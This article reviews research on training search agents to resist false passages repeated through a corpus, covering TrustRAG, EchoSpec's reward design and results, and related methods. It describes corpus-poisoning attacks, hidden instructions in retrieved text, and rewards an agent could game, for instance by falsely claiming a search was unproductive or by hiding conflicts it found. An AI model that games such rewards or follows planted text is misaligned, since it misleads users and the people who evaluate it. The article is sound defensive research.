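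On the question of when William Flannery's employer, Hearst, started in publishing, TrustRAG removed the passages that repeated the false date, 1890. Nothing about Hearst's start in publishing was left, and the model abstained. Abstaining is better than giving a false date, but the user still doesn't learn that the answer is 1887.

The model had searched for Flannery, and the article on Hearst is a poor match for that query. Some filters run before the search tool cuts the list to three passages, so lower-ranked passages can replace the ones they remove. That helps only if the right article is somewhere on the list. Otherwise the agent has to write a different query.

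Eight echoes cut the undefended model's accuracy from about 18% to 5.5%. TrustRAG recovered about a third of that loss, raising accuracy to 9.4%. The share of runs that found the primary evidence rose only from 7.1% to 11.4%. An agent may search again when a filter empties its results, but the new search may not be useful. On the question about "The Story", for example, the model with TrustRAG next looked up an unrelated track, "Grace in Gravity", and then gave up.

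Forcing Search-R1 to run at least three searches makes it find the evidence more often, but it still defers on 55.5% of its correct answers under eight echoes. When Yang and colleagues also told it to verify the intermediate step, such as who Flannery's employer was, it deferred on 58.7%. Under the same rule and instruction, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B found the evidence in 27.5% of runs and answered only 7.8% of questions correctly.

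### How EchoSpec trains an agent

EchoSpec, a method from Yang and colleagues' paper of the same name, changes the model instead. It combines altered copies of the corpus, demonstrations of good searching, and reinforcement learning.

The training set has 3,968 multi-step questions, and for each one the researchers know which passage establishes the answer. They change the corpus in five ways, each with a known right response. The Hearst question comes from the test set, but it illustrates the scheme:

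| Change to the corpus | Right response |
|---|---|
| None | 1887 |
| Add paraphrases of the Hearst passage | 1887 |
| Add echoes that give 1890 | 1887 |
| Add echoes that give 1887 | 1887 |
| Edit the Hearst passage to give 1890 | 1890 |
| Hide every passage that gives the answer | Abstain |

An agent that believes whatever it reads most often will fail when the echoes are false, and one that always answers from memory will fail when the Hearst passage changes. Writing style shouldn't reveal which echoes are false, since they differ from the true ones only in the answer. The agent has to find the Hearst passage to get every row right.

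Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes shows, and untrained models rarely search past the first echoes. Yang and colleagues therefore begin with demonstrations from a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. They give it a note that names the chain of articles leading to the answer, and tell it to search for names in the question rather than for the answer stated on a page. Without this help, it defers to echoes about as often as the smaller model.

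They keep a demonstration only if it passes three checks:

- The run must retrieve the primary evidence and answer correctly. If the evidence is hidden, it must search at least three times and then abstain.
- The model may search for an article named in the note only if the name appears in the question or in a passage it has already retrieved. It can't jump to Hearst just because the note mentions him.
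- Its reasoning must not refer to the note.

This leaves 3,582 demonstrations, 940 of them with false echoes. Yang and colleagues delete the note from each demonstration and train the smaller model to imitate what remains, so that it learns to search this way without the note.

The last stage is reinforcement learning on the altered corpora. False echoes make up 40% of the altered cases and hidden evidence another 25%. The reward depends on how the run ends:

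| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, primary evidence retrieved | 1 |
| Abstention when the evidence is hidden | 1 |
| Right answer, primary evidence not retrieved | 0.25 |
| Abstention when the evidence is available | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −0.1 |

The agent also earns a bonus for what it retrieved, whatever it then answers:

bonus = 0.3 × (1 if it retrieved the primary evidence + 0.5 × share of intermediate articles retrieved)

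An agent that retrieves the articles on Flannery and Hearst and answers 1887 earns 1 + 0.45 = 1.45. If it retrieves both but answers 1890, it earns −0.1 + 0.45 = 0.35, which is more than the 0.25 for an agent that copies 1887 from a true echo without finding either article. The reward therefore ranks a good search with a wrong answer above a correct answer from an unsupported page, whereas an exact-match reward would rank the correct answer higher.

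The agent gets the same bonus whether it answers or abstains, so the bonus doesn't affect which it should choose once it has finished searching. Yang and colleagues also leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. During both training and testing, the search tool hides passages the agent has already seen. A full training run takes about two hours on four large GPUs.

On the Hearst question, the trained agent searched for "William Flannery architect" and got the echoes along with Flannery's own article, which names Hearst as his employer. It then searched for Hearst's biography. Its third search, on Hearst's entry into publishing, found the passage that gives 1887.

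### What the training achieved

The table shows how each stage affected Qwen2.5-7B. The figures for EchoSpec and for demonstrations alone are averages over three training runs.

| Training | Deference, 1 echo | Deference, 8 echoes | Evidence reach, 8 echoes | Accuracy, 8 echoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| Exact-match reward | 35.2% | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% |
| EchoSpec, demonstrations only | 20.8% | 47.2% | 21.0% | 13.9% |
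| EchoSpec, no demonstrations | 45.4% | 69.4% | 9.4% | 5.2% |
| EchoSpec, complete | 14.3% | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% |
| EchoSpec with TrustRAG | 13.8% | 12.8% | 29.4% | 19.0% |

The complete method halved deference under eight echoes and cut it by two-thirds under one. None of the seven released agents did better than 58.6% under eight echoes, but comparing them with EchoSpec is a little unfair because they weren't trained on this kind of attack. A better comparison is the model that trained on the altered corpora without the demonstrations. It deferred more often than the untrained model, so practice with false documents didn't help a model that hadn't first learned how to search past them.

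EchoSpec also helped with other models and search engines. It reduced deference under eight echoes to 30.4% for Qwen2.5-3B and 30.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. When the 7B agent used search engines it had not trained on, the rates were 29.4% and 25.1%.

However, the demonstrations need to come from a stronger model. When Qwen2.5-7B produced its own, with the same kind of note, the finished agent deferred on 51.5% of its correct answers. It reached the evidence in 23.5% of runs, nearly as often as the standard version, so most of its shortfall came from failing to reject the echoes rather than failing to find the evidence.

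Other results also suggest that the training improved how the agent uses evidence as well as how it searches. Search-R1 with forced searches reached the evidence slightly more often than EchoSpec (29.5% against 25.8%) but answered fewer questions correctly (11.0% against 16.7%). When EchoSpec retrieved the evidence under eight echoes, it deferred on only 5.6% of its clean-correct questions in one test set and 13.0% in the other, compared with 30.8% for the untrained model over both sets. Easier questions may explain some of this, but an improvement in using evidence would fit badly with Yang and colleagues' view that agents already weigh evidence well once they have it.

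Yang and colleagues did one training run without the bonus and another without the lower reward for unsupported right answers. Neither change affected deference under eight echoes by more than run-to-run variation. Removing the penalty for wrong answers didn't raise deference either, but abstention on hidden-evidence questions fell from 39.6% to 20.6% in the comparable run.

### What EchoSpec doesn't fix

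Even after this training, the agent's accuracy was more than a third lower with eight echoes than on the clean corpus (16.7% versus 27.3%). Accuracy was low in both cases because the questions are hard for a small model, not because of EchoSpec.

It also abstained on 37.6% of questions whose evidence the researchers had hidden, compared with 49.2% for the untrained model. It abstained on 27.8% when the evidence was available, so an abstention remains a weak sign that evidence is missing. The result was better for Llama, whose abstention rate on hidden-evidence questions rose from 5.0% to 52.5%, compared with 25.0% when the evidence was available.

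A more serious concern is that the protection depends on which model wrote the echoes. EchoSpec's deference rate was 19.0% on the test set with echoes written by Qwen3-32B, which also wrote the training echoes, but 38.8% on the test set with echoes written by Phi-4. The untrained model's rates on the two sets were 57.1% and 60.5%, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the gap.

Most of the difference came from runs that missed the evidence. In those, the agent deferred on 31.9% of its clean-correct questions with Qwen3 echoes and 57.0% with Phi-4 echoes. It seems to have partly learned to recognise one model's phrasing. The average of 28.9% is therefore too low a forecast for falsehoods from a new author, and 38.8% is a better one.

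Every echo in both sets is also a short claim without support, whereas a liar on the open web could write a full and plausible biography of Hearst. EchoSpec's training would encourage an agent to believe that biography, because in one of the altered corpora the right response is to repeat whatever the edited Hearst article says. Trusting the article is reasonable if only its real editors can change it, but an agent on the web must first work out which page is the real article.

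### Other ways to train on bad evidence

ZeroSearch is another reason to doubt that exposure to poor documents during training is enough to reduce the effect. Sun, Qiao and colleagues trained it in 2025 with a language model in place of a search engine. The language model wrote both useful and noisy documents, with more noisy ones as training progressed. Yet ZeroSearch deferred more often than any other released agent in Yang and colleagues' test, at every number of echoes.

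Its lead under eight echoes is less than a point, and its training differed from the other agents' in several ways, so this result doesn't show that noisy training does harm. A likely reason noisy training gave no protection is that an agent can learn to skip an unhelpful document without learning to doubt one that answers the question.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption from Contaminated Retrieval*, penalised the adoption of false material directly. Their SelectBench data mixes true evidence with wrong summaries, outdated claims and hidden instructions. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on it with this reward:

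- 1 for a correct and complete answer that adopts nothing forbidden
- −1 for adopting a forbidden statement or hidden instruction, or for not using the search tool
- 0 for anything else, such as a wrong answer that adopts nothing forbidden

Very long responses also lost points. In one version, fixed rules matched phrases in the response, and in the other, a DeepSeek model judged the response.

| Model | Strict success | Correct and complete | Adopted something forbidden |
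|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.5% | 84.9% | 72.6% |
| Trained with rules | 25.5% | 84.9% | 69.2% |
| Trained with a judge | 26.5% | 86.8% | 68.9% |

Strict success means a correct and complete answer with nothing forbidden in it. The judge-trained model's gain is 13 of the 325 test questions. The difference has a p-value of 0.024 on its own, but 0.217 after correction for the study's nine comparisons. The improvement may be real, but this test can't establish it. The model didn't get better at ignoring hidden instructions.

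The test also differs from real searching because each question has one fixed search result, which the model gets whatever query it writes, so it can learn to select from what it has but not to look for something better.

The high adoption rates may also be too high, because the rules scan the model's reasoning as well as its answer. A model that quotes a false claim while considering it may count as having adopted it. A forbidden phrase counts against the model unless a negation comes shortly before it or a word such as "false" follows it. If 1890 were a forbidden answer, "1887, not 1890" would pass, but "1887, though several pages give 1890" would probably score −1. A model trained on these rules could learn not to mention a conflict that the user would want to know about.

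In *MetaResearcher*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a training environment whose documents change over time, so that an agent might read a finding, its retraction and a later replication. The environment also includes fabricated articles in the style of prestigious journals, apparent experts who contradict each other, and articles in which only some paragraphs are false. The reward combines credit for correct answers, short searches, signs of reflection, and varied queries and websites.

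This design is so far untested. Yu and colleagues hope for a 20% gain in robustness, but they describe their experiments as planned and report no results. Parts of the reward also look easy to exploit. An agent can earn points by writing that its earlier search was unproductive, whether or not it was. The reward for variety counts different web domains, so eight websites that repeat one source would score as well as eight independent sources.

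### Checking results against a goal

Another approach is to make the agent assess each set of results before it continues. *RE-Searcher* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) has the agent write a goal, such as finding a birthplace, beside each query and then state whether the results met it. During training, GPT-4o-mini checks these judgements, and the agent receives a reward of 0.1 for each correct one, in addition to a reward for the correct answer and format.

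This extra reward made the agent's judgements clearly more reliable; without it, they were right only about half the time, no better than chance. The reward also raised exact-match accuracy by about 6 points on the multi-step dataset 2WikiMultiHopQA and 7 on a smaller one, Bamboogle, but the average gain over all the datasets was less than a point.

The robustness test changed the agent's first query but not the documents. GPT-4o-mini deleted, added or replaced one word, which can produce quite different results. Fu and colleagues found that answers went from right to wrong at a rate 8.6 percentage points lower for RE-Searcher than for a Search-R1 agent of the same size. This shows that reflection helps an agent recover from a bad search, which is useful after a false page has misled it.

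Scoring the agent's reflection probably helps much less when the false page states an answer. If the goal is to find the year Hearst entered publishing, a page that gives 1890 meets that goal. The judge sees the goal, the results and the agent's verdict, and checks only whether they are consistent, so an agent could earn full marks for its reflection while accepting the false date.

### Training the agent to trust its memory

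An agent can also reject a false document because it remembers the correct answer. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes a method, Knowledgeable-R1, that trains models to do this. The model answers each question several times with the retrieved passages and several times without them. If an answer from memory is correct, training makes the model more likely to write the same words when the passages are present. In the Hearst example, a model that remembers 1887 would learn to give that date even after reading 1890.

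If the remembered answer is wrong, training makes that answer less likely, but the method weakens this penalty so that the model doesn't stop using its memory. A coefficient between 0.01 and 1 sets the strength of the penalty. On one dataset, the coefficient fell to 0.01 within eight training steps, so wrong remembered answers received almost no penalty.

The main tests use ConFiQA, which supplies either correct passages or ones with invented facts, and the model can't search. Half of the training passages were false for both Knowledgeable-R1 and an ordinary GRPO baseline, which was rewarded only for correct answers. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on the multi-step questions.

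| Method | Correct passages | False passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.7% | 13.5% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 77.6% | 26.9% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 75.1% | 43.9% |

Ordinary GRPO doubled accuracy when the passages were false and also improved it when they were correct. Like the *GraphEcho* results, this suggests that clean training data contributes to the problem. Knowledgeable-R1 raised accuracy by another 17 points with false passages but lowered it by 2.5 points with correct ones. It kept its advantage as the number of misleading passages rose from one to eight, with its accuracy falling only from 43.9% to 40.1%.

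The gains depend heavily on how often false passages appear in training. When 1% of the training passages were false, Knowledgeable-R1 scored 17.3% on false passages, against 14.3% for ordinary GRPO. At 25%, the scores were 29.3% and 20.0%. The paper argues that even the 1% mixture taught the model a genuine rule for when to distrust a passage, but a three-point gain is weak evidence for that.

Knowledgeable-R1 made little difference when search results mixed true and false passages, as they often do. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 76.3% on such mixtures, one point above ordinary GRPO. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 73.7%, three points below GRPO. The method helps most when the model knows the answer and the documents don't contain it.

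Huang and colleagues worry about the opposite habit. Their method, SOAR, aims to stop search agents from inventing facts when their results are incomplete. Each search returns two lists, one of retrieved passages and one of facts that the model recalls when it sees only the query. Before answering, the agent must declare which list it relied on. Its reward adds three parts:

reward = exact match + 0.2 × correct format + 0.1 × answer matches the declared source

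With a 3-billion-parameter model, the reasoning didn't depend on the supplied information in 16.1% of cases under Search-R1 and 4.1% under SOAR. Without the extra reward, SOAR's rate was 6.8%, so most of the reduction came from the two lists.

Huang and colleagues then replaced the correct evidence with misleading text in 5% of the training cases, choosing questions the model could answer from memory. Average accuracy fell 1.9 points for SOAR (from 44.8% to 42.9%) and 3.9 points for Search-R1 (from 41.5% to 37.6%). The rate of ungrounded reasoning rose 0.3 points for SOAR and 2.2 points for Search-R1.

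These tests used ordinary documents, so they measure the damage from bad training data, not resistance to false pages when answering. SOAR's reward might even weaken that resistance, because an agent that copies 1890 from a false page and declares an external source still earns the 0.1 for consistency, since its answer matches its source.

The corrupted cases closely resemble those Knowledgeable-R1 trains on, in which the document is false and the agent's memory is correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that such cases lead ordinary agents to rely too much on what they remember. Training that protects an agent from false documents can therefore make it worse at using true ones.

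### The cost of rejecting true documents

When a document contradicts a model's memory, either could be wrong. Knowledgeable-R1's results allow a rough estimate of the exchange. On the ConFiQA questions that involve several conflicting facts, the paper separates cases where the memory was right and the passage false from cases where the passage was right and the memory wrong:

| Method | Memory right, passage false | Memory wrong, passage right |
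|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 46.5% | 72.2% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 79.6% | 69.1% |

Knowledgeable-R1 gained 33.1 points in one case and lost 3.1 in the other. If *q* is the share of conflicts in which the memory is right, it does better overall when

33.1*q* > 3.1(1 − *q*)

which means when *q* is above about 9%. That is a good bargain for settled facts such as birthplaces, which the model may know well and a false page may get wrong. For current office-holders or prices, a true page will often contradict an old memory, and *q* could easily be lower than 9%.

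Developers can adjust the weight that training gives to answers that use the passages. Doubling it raised accuracy with correct passages from 75.5% to 78.0% and lowered accuracy with false ones from 37.3% to 32.7%, which was still well above the 19.7% for ordinary GRPO.

Distrusting repeated claims has a similar drawback, because repeated claims are often true. When the corpus contained eight copies of a true claim, TrustRAG cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from about 47% to 23% because it discarded true copies along with false ones.

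EchoSpec kept more of the benefit, answering about 44% of questions correctly with eight true echoes, compared with about 56% for Search-R1. With false echoes, EchoSpec answered 16.7% correctly and Search-R1 answered 6.8%. If every question came with eight echoes, EchoSpec would give more correct answers than Search-R1 only when fewer than about 44% of the repeated claims were true. Even above that threshold, EchoSpec would sometimes abstain where Search-R1 gives a wrong answer, an advantage that accuracy doesn't measure.

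The corpora with edited evidence test whether an agent accepts a good source that contradicts what it remembers. EchoSpec gave the edited answer on about 15% of questions, compared with 27% answered correctly on the clean corpus. Search-R1 fell less, from 26% to 17%, and the base version of AutoRefine fell from 33% to 22%. Yang and colleagues report that EchoSpec sometimes abstained when an edited passage conflicted with its memory. This was too cautious, because the agent had just found the best available source.
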